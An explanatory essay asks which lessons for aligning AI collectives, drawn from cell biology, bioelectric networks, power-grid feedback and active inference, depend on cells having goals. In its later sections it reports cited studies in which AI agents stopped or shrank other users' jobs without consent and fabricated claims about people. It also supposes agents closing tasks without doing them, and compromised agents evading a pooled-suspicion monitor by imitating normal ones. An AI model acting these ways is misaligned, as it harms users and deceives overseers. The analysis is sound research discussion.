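# Which lessons from multicellular life for aligning AI collectives depend on cells having goals

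## What is borrowed from multicellular life, and what a cellular goal could mean

An animal's body is a collective of cells. An adult human has tens of trillions of them, all descended from one fertilised egg, and most take in nutrients, sense their surroundings and react. No cell directs the rest, yet together they build organs of the right size and shape and keep them in repair for decades. Several researchers and at least one company have proposed the body as a model for aligning AI collectives, which means making them act as people intend. An AI collective is a group of AI agents that act on shared tasks, resources or messages, so that the result depends on how the agents interact. They reason that if signals and connections can bind cells into one body, similar arrangements might bind AI agents into a group that serves a common end.

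Much of the biology comes from Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, and his co-authors. In *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (2026), Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin treat misalignment between people and machines as a generalised form of cancer. They credit the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett with connecting the same theory of cancer to alignment in papers from 2025 and 2026. The company Softmax works on what it calls organic alignment, in which agents learn to belong to a larger whole. Active inference researchers start from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's idea that an agent predicts the outcomes of its behaviour and reduces the mismatch with what happens, as summarised in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026). These researchers apply the idea to cells in an embryo as well as to brains.

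These writers often speak of cells as having goals, memories and problems to solve. *Collective intelligence* (McMillen and Levin, 2024) attributes problem-solving to every level of biology, from molecular networks to swarms. Other biologists and philosophers reject such language outright. How much this disagreement matters for AI depends on how a given argument uses the word "goal".

### Cells, voltages and a limb that stops growing

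Cells influence one another by releasing molecules that bind to receptors on other cells and switch genes on or off. They also push and pull on their neighbours, and a change in tension can alter which genes are active.

Some of the influence is electrical. Every cell maintains a voltage across its outer membrane by moving ions (charged atoms) in and out. The ions pass through proteins called channels. The voltage affects whether some of these channels open, and so affects the ion flow that helps produce it. Nerve cells use fast changes in this voltage to carry messages. In other tissues the changes are usually slower, and they can influence whether a cell divides. Gap junctions, channels that join the insides of neighbouring cells, let ions flow directly from one to the next. Cells whose membrane voltages influence one another, largely through gap junctions, form a bioelectric network.

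Biologists widely accept that such networks exist. Lyons and colleagues make the bolder claim that a network can hold a large-scale pattern of voltages, and that this pattern determines what a whole tissue or organ builds. The best-known evidence for this claim comes from two-headed flatworms.

The standard example of cells building to a fixed form is the regrowth of a limb in the axolotl, a Mexican salamander. After an amputation, cells near the wound lose their specialised features, start dividing and form a mound called the blastema. Most of these cells come from connective tissue in the skin, according to *Modeling proximalisation in axolotl limb regeneration*, and signals from nerves and from a cap of skin over the wound keep them dividing. The blastema replaces only the lost tissue, and then growth stops. A cut at the wrist yields a hand, and a cut through the upper arm yields an elbow,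 a forearm and a hand.

Blastema cells evidently carry some trace of where they came from. *Limb blastema formation* describes an experiment in which researchers grafted blastemas from the wrist, elbow and middle of the upper arm onto hind limbs. The grafts ended up at the ankle, knee and thigh, the matching levels of the leg. Cells treated with retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin A, behaved as if they came from nearer the trunk.

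Biologists call this trace positional memory. *Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration* explains part of it by a loop between two genes, *Hand2* and *Shh*, which keep each other active. Once triggered, the loop sustains itself, and a cell in that state counts as belonging to the rear side of the limb. A burst of *Shh* easily converts front cells into rear cells, but the reverse is difficult because the loop is hard to stop. *The cellular logic of limb regeneration* (Cherubino and McCusker, 2026) describes the regrowth of the whole limb as communication between cells with different positional memories.

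Everyone in the dispute can accept this account, in which "memory" means a chemical loop that stays on. Whether the cells also have the goal of building a limb depends on what "goal" means.

### Four meanings of "the cell has a goal"

A cell's goal could be an **attractor**, a state or pattern that a system settles into from many starting points, which together form its basin. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the bottom. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) gives a general account of goals as far-from-equilibrium attractors, which last only while energy or matter flows through the system. The system compensates for any disturbance that leaves it inside the basin, and this requires no foresight or backward causation.

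The energy condition excludes the marble, which needs no energy supply to stay where it is, but it admits many other things. A pan of fluid heated from below can settle into a regular pattern of rolling currents, and few people would say the fluid aims at that pattern. Animals also tend towards death from every starting point, and biologists gain nothing by calling death a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau considers a series of attempts to repair such definitions. One of them requires two independent forces that restore the state. His counterexample is a steel pendulum hung over a magnet. Gravity and magnetism both bring it back to rest, but it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum.

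**A setpoint.** A thermostat has something the marble lacks, a value that a feedback process restores after a disturbance. A little arithmetic separates the two. Let T be the temperature of a room, T₀ the temperature outdoors and s the setting of a heater whose output grows with the gap between s and T. Then

dT/dt = a(T₀ − T) + k(s − T),

where a measures how fast heat leaks through the walls and k how strongly the heater responds. The room settles at (aT₀ + ks)/(a + k). Take a = 1, k = 9 and a setting of 20 degrees. When it is 0 degrees outside the room settles at 18, and when it is 10 degrees outside it settles at 19. Switch the heater off (k = 0) and the room simply ends up at the outdoor temperature. Both rooms have an attractor. Only the heated one defends a value against the weather.

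Bodies have many setpoints. Bedau's example is the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on the current concentration.

**A stored target.** Adding a dial to the thermostat gives it a physical record of an end state. The setting guides what the heater does, and anyone can change it without changing the walls or the heater. In the equation, turning the dial changes s but not a or k. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, considers an inner state that represents the end state and helps to produce it the most promising thing that goal-directed processes could have in common, because behaviour alone does not determine what the goal is. Some freshwater plankton, for example, rise and sink each day with the light, and probably benefit by avoiding predators. Watching them does not settle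 whether their goal is to move with the light or to avoid predators.

Axolotl limb regeneration shows why the difference between a setpoint and a stored target matters. Retinoic acid changes what the blastema builds without stopping growth, which looks like changing a setting. But the *Hand2*–*Shh* loop records only that a cell belongs to the rear of the limb, not what a hand looks like. Many such local records, together with the cells' reactions to one another, could produce the finished form without that form being stored anywhere. Levin makes the stronger claim that voltage patterns in the tissue store a record of the large-scale form.

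A part has **a goal of its own** if it pursues an end by varying its means and that end can conflict with the end of the whole. For example, an employee who wants a promotion may work harder, flatter the manager or apply to a competitor, and may hide mistakes if their interests diverge from the firm's. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition because it can't vary its means. If a window is open, it can only heat more.

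Okasha discusses two criteria from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson that bear on this meaning. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. If experimenters make the food unattractive and the rat still presses, the pressing is a habit. If they make the food depend on a different action and the rat can learn the new connection, that counts towards its having a goal. Okasha finds the second criterion too strict, though some learning seems necessary. Appearances are a poor guide to whether an animal is pursuing a goal. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach prey they can no longer see, as if they had planned the route, but experiments showed that they steer by a simple rule about horizontal lines in view.

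### The dispute over agency in cells

Lyons and colleagues define an agent as a system that actively regulates some set of states toward preferred values, and give a person cleaning a house, a bacterium and a thermostat as examples. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, also count the thermostat but exclude a chunk of granite. At minimum, they require persistence in the face of difficulties and plasticity, meaning that the system can reach its goal from different starting points and that the goal can be changed. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is a harder case than granite, because only the requirement that the goal can be changed clearly excludes it.

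By that standard cells have goals, and hardly anyone disputes the facts. The best-known critics are DiFrisco and Gawne, who wrote *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (2025). They accept that cells regulate their acidity. They explain how the bacterium *E. coli* switches between digesting glucose and digesting lactose by describing it as a system with more than one attractor, tuned by natural selection. Levin and Resnik concede that homeostasis may not need to be described in terms of agency. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which meaning of "goal" is being used.

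The remaining disagreement is over whether goal language is useful. DiFrisco and Gawne say it predicts nothing. In their view, someone who explains a healing wound by the body's goal of healing has inferred the goal from the outcome, and the explanation doesn't help predict when or why healing will fail. Feedback between known signalling molecules explains the process, they argue, and natural selection explains why the feedback has useful settings. They ask whether a stem cell that fails to specialise and dies had dying as its goal. Levin and Resnik take the opposite view of a similar case, writing that a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it miscarries.

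Part of this criticism does not apply to Levin. DiFrisco and Gawne mainly criticize the idea that organisms have a power of self-determination that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain, but Levin and Resnik say explicitly that every goal-directed process has a physical mechanism beneath it. The science writer Philip Ball objects, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, that DiFrisco and Gawne "have tilted at a broad target". The complaint about circularity does apply to Levin and Resnik, but experiments can answer it if investigators can find the stored target, rewrite it and watch the tissue build something else. They would then have evidence for the goal that is independent of what the tissue would have built anyway.

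Levin and Resnik argue that goal language should be judged by such results. In their view, a system has a goal whenever tools such as control theory and behavioural science let us predict and control it well. They compare explaining a tissue purely through chemistry to trying to understand a computer through Maxwell's equations, without mentioning algorithms. They also consider it a sign of the right level of description when a small intervention produces a large, orderly result. In their example, a stimulus applied during the first 24 hours caused a vertebrate's leg to regrow over a year and a half.

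A short trigger with a long, orderly effect is good evidence of an attractor and perhaps of a stored target, but it is no evidence that the cells have goals of their own. A small nudge that sends a marble over a ridge into the next hollow also has a large effect, and the marble has no goals. Levin and Resnik may still be right that thinking in terms of goals led them to try the experiments, and a heuristic that keeps producing discoveries deserves some credit even from people who would describe the discoveries differently.

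Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a middle position of this sort. They argue that goal explanations are brief and can suggest hypotheses, but can also mislead. For example, biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, and this hid the extent to which the workers control her. They also offer a rough test for whether something is a candidate for having goals, which is whether it can maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random spot in its normal environment. Many cells pass, but most tissues and organs fail because someone has to reconnect them to blood vessels and nerves. This is a problem for arguments that assign a grand goal to a growing limb, since by this test the goal would belong to the whole animal or, in a weaker sense, to the single cells.

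### The cognitive light cone

Levin compares goals by their size. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019) introduced the term "cognitive light cone" for the size, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue. The name comes from the light cone in physics, which marks the events that a given event can affect. Lyons and colleagues stress that only the scale of the setpoints a system can work towards counts, not the reach of its senses or limbs. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) gives examples at different scales. A bacterium tracks the sugar concentration around it, while a person can work to stabilise food prices over the coming century. A single body cell manages states that span micrometres and minutes, and cells joined in an axolotl limb restore a structure many times their own size.

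The cone can be described without goals as the extent and duration of the pattern that a feedback process restores. A sceptic can accept that coupled cells restore larger patterns than lone cells do. This description leaves out Pezzulo and Levin's suggestion, in the phrase "radius of care", that the system cares about what falls inside the cone. They also allow that the cone has many dimensions, which need not grow together. A honey bee, for example, navigates over long distances but has little reach in time. It may therefore be unclear which of two systems has the larger cone.

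### The restatement test

Most of the vocabulary can be translated in the same way. A dynamical reading describes development in terms of states, feedback, coupling and attractors, without appealing to goals, memories or decisions. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) describes even delayed gratification in dynamical terms. The system follows a path that gives up short-term gains for larger ones later, and what it has "learned" is stored in changed relationships among its parts.

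This makes it possible to check how much of an argument from cells to AI rests on cellular goals. Replace the goal words in the lesson by dynamical ones, then ask:

1. Does the advice still follow?
2. Does the biology support the restated claim?
3. Does the restated claim apply to AI agents?

The lesson one might draw from axolotl limbs depends on whether limb cells know what a finished limb looks like. If they do, and stop when they have built it, one might conclude that a team of AI agents needs a shared picture of the finished job. But growth can also be described without such knowledge. Cells with different positional records exchange signals that drive growth, and growth ends when the arrangement of cells no longer produces those signals. The same advice doesn't follow from this description, which implies that a team could do without the full picture, provided that its members keep local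 records and the signal to continue fades as the work nears completion. The biology supports the part about records well, but how growth ends at the right size needs separate evidence.

The lesson may not apply to AI agents, because their responses to a signal can change in ways that a cell's may not. A limb cell's response rule, meaning how it changes its behaviour when it receives a given signal, depends for *Shh* on the cell's receptors and gene circuits. The rule can change, as it does when a front cell becomes a rear cell, but on the sceptic's account the cell does not work out that another response would serve it better and adopt that one. An AI agent built on a language model receives its signals largely as text. Its response rule depends on its instructions, earlier messages and notes it has kept, and further training can change all of it. If the fading signal is a shrinking list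 of open tasks, for example, agents rewarded for a short list may learn to close tasks without doing them.

So someone who doubts that cells have goals may accept the restated biology and still have reason to reject the lesson for AI. An AI agent is closer to a cell where engineers can put a response rule beyond the agent's reach, for instance in a permission system that blocks an action whatever the agent concludes.

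AI agents may have goals whether or not cells do. An agent with an objective written into its instructions has a stored target that anyone can read. An agent that finds new means when blocked, and works against its group to do so, would have a goal of its own even if all cells were only regulators, like thermostats. The dispute about cells therefore settles little about AI agents themselves, but it affects what the biology is evidence for. If cells have goals of their own, every healthy body is an example of potentially conflicting agents that have been aligned, and evolution has been producing such examples for hundreds of millions of years. If cells have only setpoints and stored targets, the body shows how to couple regulators, and evidence about agents that bargain, conceal and reconsider would have to come from elsewhere, such as firms and markets.

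Lyons and colleagues move between these two positions. They introduce agency with the thermostat, but some pages later they call cells "self-interested, in economics terminology", which lets them compare bioelectric signals with prices and cells with buyers and sellers. A thermostat regulates temperature but has nothing to trade, so regulation alone doesn't show self-interest. Showing that cells are self-interested would take evidence that they try different ways to reach goals that conflict with the body's, and Lyons and colleagues offer cancer as their example.

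## Parts coordinated by a shared error signal

Parts that have nothing to trade can still serve a common end if they all react to the same disturbance. Suppose every part receives an error signal whenever the system strays from some condition, and each part acts to reduce the signal it receives. If the parts are connected in the right way, their separate reactions return the whole system to that condition. Researchers who apply this idea to AI conclude that engineers can worry less about each agent's aims and more about the signals that link the agents.

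### The virtual governor

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026) gives the most general form of the argument. It starts from a condition that the parts can only meet together. For example, a power grid must generate as much as its users consume, a market must clear, and an embryo must take on the form of its species. When the system violates the condition, some shared quantity changes, such as the grid's frequency, a price or a pattern of voltages across a tissue. Each part responds to the local value of that quantity, so a shopper can respond to the price of a loaf without knowing anything about the millions of people whose decisions affected it. If these responses tend to reduce the violation, the system behaves as if it were minimising some objective. That objective is the virtual governor, a term that goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's account of power grids.

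On this account, the parts only have to respond to the signal. They need not "explicitly represent, perceive, understand, or endorse a global objective", and that objective may therefore match nobody's intentions. The paper acknowledges this and leaves it to experiments to determine what a given governor will favour. So a group of AI agents could be perfectly aligned with its virtual governor and still do something that no person wants.

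The paper describes the parts as self-interested agents with incentives, but the argument also works for parts without interests, such as generators, which only follow a response rule. In dynamical terms, the lesson is that a system corrects itself if a shared quantity tracks its deviation and the parts respond by pushing that quantity back towards its normal value. If generators instead added power when the frequency rose, the same signal would drive the grid further from balance. Some of the paper's other examples contain no such feedback loop. It counts the centre of gravity of a hollow sphere as a virtual governor, but no part of the sphere adjusts in response to it, so the example doesn't support a claim about signals.

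### Two generators and 100 missing megawatts

The generators in a power grid turn in step, and the frequency of the current falls when users draw more power than the generators supply. Take two generators, one that adds 200 megawatts for each hertz the frequency falls and one that adds 300. Users now switch on another 100 megawatts of equipment. Let x be the deviation from the normal frequency in hertz, and M a measure of the inertia of the spinning machines. Then

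M dx/dt = −(200 + 300)x − 100.

The frequency stops changing at x = −100/500 = −0.2. By then the first generator has added 200 × 0.2 = 40 megawatts and the second has added 60. Neither had information about the total load or the other machine.

The grid is in balance again, but the frequency is still 0.2 hertz too low. The heated room that settled at 18 degrees on a setting of 20 had the same problem. Each machine adds power only while there is an error, so a lasting load requires a lasting error. Integral feedback removes it by accumulating the error over time. Add a correction u that grows for as long as the frequency is too low and shrinks for as long as it is too high:

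M dx/dt = −500x + u − 100,

du/dt = −cx,

where c sets how quickly the correction builds up. The second equation comes to rest only at x = 0, and the first then requires u = 100. The frequency returns to normal, and the correction supplies the full 100 megawatts although nothing measured the new load.

The controller stores the normal frequency but no representation of a balanced grid. Even so, integral feedback is hard to decentralise completely. If both generators accumulate the error separately and their meters differ by a hundredth of a hertz, no frequency makes both errors zero, so one generator will keep raising its output while the other keeps lowering its own. Grid operators commonly avoid this by having a control centre calculate the slow correction and send it to the generators. So the example that gave the virtual governor its name depends, in practice, on some central control.

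Living tissue can manage without even the stored number. Karin and Alon (2017), in *Biphasic response as a mechanism against mutant takeover in tissue homeostasis circuits*, describe tissues in which the number of cells, Z, affects a signal, y, and the signal sets the cells' growth rate g(y), meaning division minus death:

dZ/dt = Z g(y), which is the same as d(ln Z)/dt = g(y).

Here u is the logarithm of the cell number, which keeps changing until g(y) = 0, and this happens at only one level of the signal. Beta cells in the pancreas, for example, multiply when blood glucose is high, and the insulin they release lowers it. If the body becomes less sensitive to insulin, the cells multiply until glucose returns to its usual fasting level of about 5 millimoles per litre. The body can maintain this setpoint without storing it as a target, because it is the level at which cell division and death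 cancel out. The biology behind this version of the lesson is solid.

### Stress sharing in a simulated embryo

Levin and his colleagues propose a more specific signal, stress, which they define as the distance between a system's current state and its setpoint. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* suggests that cells pass stress to one another using the same molecules that mark their own stress. A cell then cannot tell whether the problem is its own or a neighbour's, and it acts in either case.

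Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, tested the idea in a simulation. The cells were black and white squares in a scrambled picture, and the target was a smiling face that the researchers had chosen. A square counted as stressed if it had the wrong colour for its position. Stressed squares moved towards places that needed their colour by swapping with other stressed squares, but they got stuck when they reached squares that were already correct. With stress sharing, a blocked square passed its stress on to the correct squares in its way, which opened a passage and closed it afterwards.

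An evolutionary algorithm bred such pictures for 1,000 generations, each time keeping the 10% that came closest to the face after rearranging. On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, populations with stress sharing produced a perfect face by about generation 400. At generation 1,000, populations whose squares could not move had reached a fitness of 0.975 out of 1, while those whose squares moved without sharing stress had reached only 0.91. On a 50 by 50 grid, no population produced a perfect face within the 1,000 generations, and populations with stress sharing did no better than those whose squares could not move.

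The simulation shows that a right of way helps pieces reach their places, but not that a shared signal can replace a plan, because the program computed each square's stress by comparing it with the finished picture. Squares already in the correct place also lost nothing by letting others through, whereas in the theory shared stress unsettles the neighbours. Shreesha and Levin describe the molecular mechanisms of stress sensing in real tissue as largely unknown. They suggest a heat-shock protein that also occurs outside cells as one possible carrier of the signal.

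They also asked whether an observer who saw only the pattern of stress could work out what the squares were building. For a thumbs-up target, the stress map grew slightly more similar to the target as the picture formed, but for the face, the similarity fell from about 0.47 to 0.25. They concluded that an observer probably could not identify the target. People who watch only the error signals in an AI collective may likewise be unable to tell what it is converging on.

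### The comparison with prices

Lyons and colleagues argue that prices coordinate people in the way that shared stress coordinates cells. They say any large collective faces two obstacles: its members have no reason to accommodate one another, and they would not know how to if they did. They imagine someone who buys a loaf of bread to replace a mouldy one. The purchase pushes the price up slightly, so other shoppers buy a little less, which leaves bread for the person who needed it. The other shoppers cannot tell from the price whose need raised it, so they respond to it as a problem of their own. Profit passes on benefits in the same way, by rewarding a baker who never experiences the customer's relief.

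They conclude that alignment is mainly an engineering problem of building such channels, rather than instilling the right values in AI systems. They argue that people should draw AI agents into the price system and whatever else binds individuals into a society. They call it meaningless to ask whether an agent is aligned in isolation.

Prices differ from cell signals in ways that weaken this conclusion. A need affects the price only if there is money behind it, so a hungry person who can't afford a second loaf doesn't raise the price by wanting one. Lyons and colleagues write that with stress sharing, no part is content until all are, and they call this an economic equilibrium. But a market can be in equilibrium, with supply equal to demand at the going price, while many people have no bread.

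Unlike cells, buyers also consider what else they could do with their money, and may stockpile bread or look for another baker. Markets are therefore evidence about agents with goals of their own, whether or not cells have goals. For AI agents that bargain and plan, markets are a more relevant comparison than cells. But markets depend on someone enforcing property and payment, and on prices that cover the important effects of what people do. Lyons and colleagues liken the effects that prices leave out to cancer.

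### Whether alignment requires a virtual governor

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* argues that this mechanism is the only way to align a decentralised system whose parts do not represent the system's goals, because parts that did not respond to a signal of the deviation could not systematically correct it.

That is plausible for correction, but parts can also coordinate in advance. Drivers who keep to the right avoid collisions without any signal about the traffic as a whole. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tried a rule of this kind on AI agents choosing between a large and a small server. Each of nine agents received a private random number between 0 and 1. The rule sent agents with a number below 0.22 to the small server and the rest to the large one. Agents running on two of the models followed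 the rule exactly and completed an average of 7.46 out of a possible eight jobs without seeing one another's choices.

Such a rule fails if a server breaks down and nobody tells the agents. So one can defend the narrower claim that parts can't correct a disturbance no rule foresaw unless information about it reaches them. The paper's claim, as worded, also excludes many AI collectives, since people can tell an AI agent what the group is trying to achieve.

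The paper also appeals to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Arrow required that the group prefer one option to another if everyone does, and that its ranking of two options depend only on how the individuals rank those two. He proved that every rule that meets these requirements has a dictator, an individual whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

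Arrow's dictator is one of the individuals, but the paper interprets it as an ordering that emerges from the whole system, and so as a virtual governor. In the grid, a dictator would be a single generator that alone determined the outcome for both, whereas the drop of 0.2 hertz depends on how both generators respond.

A group of three people can illustrate Arrow's theorem. One person ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. A points system, with two points for a first place and one for a second, does give a consistent ranking (in this case a three-way tie) and has no dictator, but it lets a person's opinion of C affect how the group ranks A against B. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't show that every coherent group has a governing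 preference, and if anything it suggests that a decentralised group may have no coherent preference at all.

### Shared signals among AI agents

Engineers can borrow signalling mechanisms from cells without taking a view on whether cells have goals. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) compares cells and AI agents by their interfaces and by how their parts coordinate, "rather than literal biological mechanism". *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026) uses simulations to compare biological designs with plain alternatives and test whether the borrowing is worthwhile.

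One design imitates the way cells ration energy by rejecting low-priority operations when its budget runs low. It was compared with a simple counter that draws down its budget until nothing is left. Under bursty demand, the rationing system completed 100% of critical operations while resources were short, against 39.8% for the counter. The comparison was uneven because the rationing system's budget received regular refills and the counter's did not. A version without the design's most elaborate component, which reacts to how fast the budget is falling, also completed 100%. The benchmark therefore supports a simple priority rule, which an engineer could have written without knowing any biology.

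Another design imitates quorum sensing, in which bacteria release a molecule and change their behaviour once its concentration passes a threshold. Each simulated agent adds its level of suspicion to a shared total, old contributions fade, and an alarm sounds when the total is high enough. With 40% of the agents compromised, the alarm sounded in 71% to 87% of time steps, and it never sounded in groups without compromised agents. A majority vote detected almost nothing, since 40% of the agents rarely outvote the other 60%. When any single agent could raise the alarm, the group caught nearly everything but had false alarms in 5% to 18% of time steps.

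Pooling with decay appears to filter noise well. However, the compromised agents in this simulation broadcast high suspicion themselves, averaging about 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.15 for normal agents. If they imitated normal agents, the pool would look the same as a healthy group's and the alarm would not go off. Banu acknowledges that real attackers may adapt.

Neither benchmark involved language models, which are harder to coordinate in one respect. The two generators add graded amounts of power that sum to what is needed, whereas AI agents that run on the same model and receive the same information tend to make the same all-or-nothing choice. In a control experiment, Ezaki and colleagues showed 16 agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 first chose the large server, which had room for six. The ten that failed all switched to the small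 server, which had room for two, and the remaining eight all went back to the large one. The agents finished sooner when they did not see the counts.

In the main experiment, the large server broke down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. In the final round, nine jobs were left, and the large server had room for six and the small one for two. Ezaki and colleagues told every agent, truthfully, that the large server had just completed a request. Four of the five models then sent all or nearly all of their requests there and finished about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the small server and finished fewer than five. If each agent had independently chosen the large server with a probability of about 0.74, the group would have finished 7.40 jobs on average.

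Making the agents differ from one another helped with two of the models. When each agent also received its own random number, with no instructions for using it, groups running on GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs, up from 6.00. When all nine agents received the same number, they completed 5.12. Unlike limb cells, which already differ in their positional records, copies of a language model differ only if something makes them.

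These agents had similar jobs, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people. It compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The single agent did better in all four settings. On the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, while the single agent achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

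Larger teams did worse, partly because many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher, so groups sometimes got better results while harming individual users.

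Some messages arrived too late. When a group placed a shared order, one user's special request went out to the agent that finalised the order at least 94% of the time, but that agent had it in view at the decisive moment at most 67% of the time. In other cases, agents had the information but did not act on it. At the clinic, some patients' details arrived in pieces over several calls. When the Opus 5 teams failed to book these patients in time, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact before its last action in 57% of cases.

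Fixes aimed at these failures helped. A check that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of the Opus 5 episodes that had previously failed, while running them again rescued 46%. For the merge queue, telling Opus 5 agents which changes mattered most was enough. Paliskara and colleagues did not try a price or any other automatic signal of scarcity, so how much one would have helped is unknown. But the merge queue fix worked by giving every agent the collective objective, which a virtual governor should make unnecessary.

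### When a part misreports or changes its response

A generator can't falsify the grid's frequency, because the frequency is a physical result of the imbalance, but an AI agent can write anything about its needs. If a scheduler favours urgent jobs, an agent gains by calling every job urgent, and once the others do the same, the scheduler can't use the label to rank jobs. Shreesha and Levin's simulation has the same weakness, because a square that always signalled stress would get a passage wherever it went.

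Paliskara and colleagues found that AI agents send unreliable messages. In the group orders and bookings, agents made claims about people that had no basis in their information in 58% of Opus 5 team episodes and 53% of Sonnet 5 ones. Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, without a check against human judgements, and the study does not establish that the fabrications caused the teams' poor results. The fabrications are still a good reason not to treat agents' messages as measurements.

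Prices offer some protection, because a buyer who exaggerates a need has to pay for it. Engineers can also base the signal on things the platform measures directly, such as tokens used or requests refused.

Even an accurate signal can't coordinate the parts if they change how they respond to it. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* describes participation as incentivised but not obligatory, and leaves to future work the question of when agents will reject their governor. In cells, this kind of failure is well understood and involves no goals. Karin and Alon show that the feedback loops that control tissue size are vulnerable to mutants that mis-sense the signal. Suppose a mutant beta cell responds to glucose as if there were three times as much. At the normal level of 5, it behaves as if the level were 15, and multiplies. Its descendants stop multiplying only when glucose has fallen to about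 1.7, a level that is dangerously low for the body and at which the normal cells die off.

Something similar seems to happen in the oesophagus of mice. In *Simulations reveal that different responses to cell crowding determine the expansion*, a model could reproduce the rapid spread of one kind of mutant cell only if those cells did not respond to the crowding that held other cells back.

Karin and Alon propose that some tissues defend themselves against mutants that misread the signal by making it toxic at both extremes. Very high glucose kills beta cells, so a mutant that mistakes a glucose level of 5 for 15 dies. But mutants that misread the signal only slightly still gain an advantage, and the defence is risky. If glucose actually climbs too high, healthy cells die, insulin falls and glucose climbs further, a runaway process that resembles diabetes. The defence may also conflict with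 fast repair. In the model that Simons and Karin (2025) describe in *Cell cycle criticality as a mechanism for robust cell population control*, the arrangements that repair a tissue fastest are not the ones that best eliminate misreading mutants.

The defence also works only while the mutants are rare, because once there are enough of them, they move the signal to the level that suits them. A mutation starts in a single cell, but in an AI collective made of copies of one model, retraining or a new line of reasoning could change the response of every copy at once, leaving no healthy majority to hold the signal at its proper level. For such a collective, it is safer to enforce the important responses from outside the agents, for example with a rationing rule or a check that blocks an order until the agent has read its messages.

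## Cells that share one model of the body

Active inference researchers explain development by proposing that every cell carries the same model of the finished body, infers its place in that body from the signals around it, and then behaves as a cell in that place should. This is nearly the opposite of coordination through shared error signals, which can work even if no part represents the whole. The corresponding advice for AI is to give all agents in a collective a common model, so that each can find its role and predict what the others will do.

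### Prediction error and free energy

A generative model describes how hidden causes produce observations. For example, a doctor who knows that measles causes spots can work backwards from a patient's spots to diagnose measles. A cell can't observe its position directly, but if it had a model of which signals occur where, it could infer its position from the signals it receives. The prediction error is the difference between the signal the model predicts and the signal the cell receives.

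Free energy, in the statistical sense used here, measures how badly a belief and a signal fit the model. For a signal s,

F = −ln p(s) + D.

Here p(s) is the probability of the signal under the model, so the first term is large when the signal is surprising. D measures how far the current belief is from the belief obtained by applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to the signal. It is zero when the two beliefs are the same and positive otherwise.

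Suppose a cell's model contains two places, head and tail, which are equally likely at the start. A molecule is present 90% of the time in the head and 30% of the time in the tail, so the model gives it a 60% chance overall. If the cell detects the molecule, Bayes' rule gives a 0.75 probability that the cell is in the head. If the cell keeps its original belief of 0.5, its free energy is 0.51 + 0.14 = 0.65. Updating the belief removes the second term and leaves 0.51. A cell that detects nothing can't get below 0.92 by updating, but it can move to where the molecule is and reach 0.51.

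A cell can lower its free energy by changing its belief or by acting, and active inference combines the two. An agent's model assigns a high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers, and the agent acts to make those predictions come true, so active inference has no separate category for goals.

### Eight simulated cells

In *Knowing one's place* (2015), Friston, Levin and colleagues simulated eight cells that build a simple creature with a head, a body and a tail. Every cell had the same table, which listed the creature's eight places and the mix of four chemicals that a cell releases in each. All cells released one of the chemicals, which mainly controlled their spacing. The other three marked the type of cell.

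A cell sensed the chemicals inside it and those arriving from other cells, which weakened with distance. It also sensed fixed gradients that the researchers had laid across the whole surface. It responded by moving towards the levels it expected to sense at its presumed place and releasing the chemicals its table listed for that place.

A cell can recognise its place only from the signals of neighbours that have already found theirs, and at the start none have. All eight cells began at the same point, with only small random biases towards one place or another. Over time they became more sensitive to one another's signals. As a cell's bias towards one place grew, it released the matching chemicals, which changed the evidence available to the others.

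The cells quickly spread out, and by about the eighth of 32 time steps they had taken on different types. Their total free energy rose briefly, because they dispersed too fast, and then fell sharply. When the simulation stopped, the creature had the right overall form, but some cells were still slightly unsure whether they belonged to the head or the body, or to the body or the tail. None confused head with tail.

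In another run, Friston and colleagues cut the group in two after eight steps and duplicated the cells in each half. Both halves reorganised towards a whole creature, though the head half did so more slowly.

They also changed the cells' sensitivity to signals without changing the table. When they suppressed the outside gradients, the cells never settled on an identity. When they made the cells more sensitive to the vertical gradient, the creature was squashed. Making the cells less sensitive to the chemical released by head cells shrank the head. So a correct shared model doesn't protect a collective whose signals are distorted.

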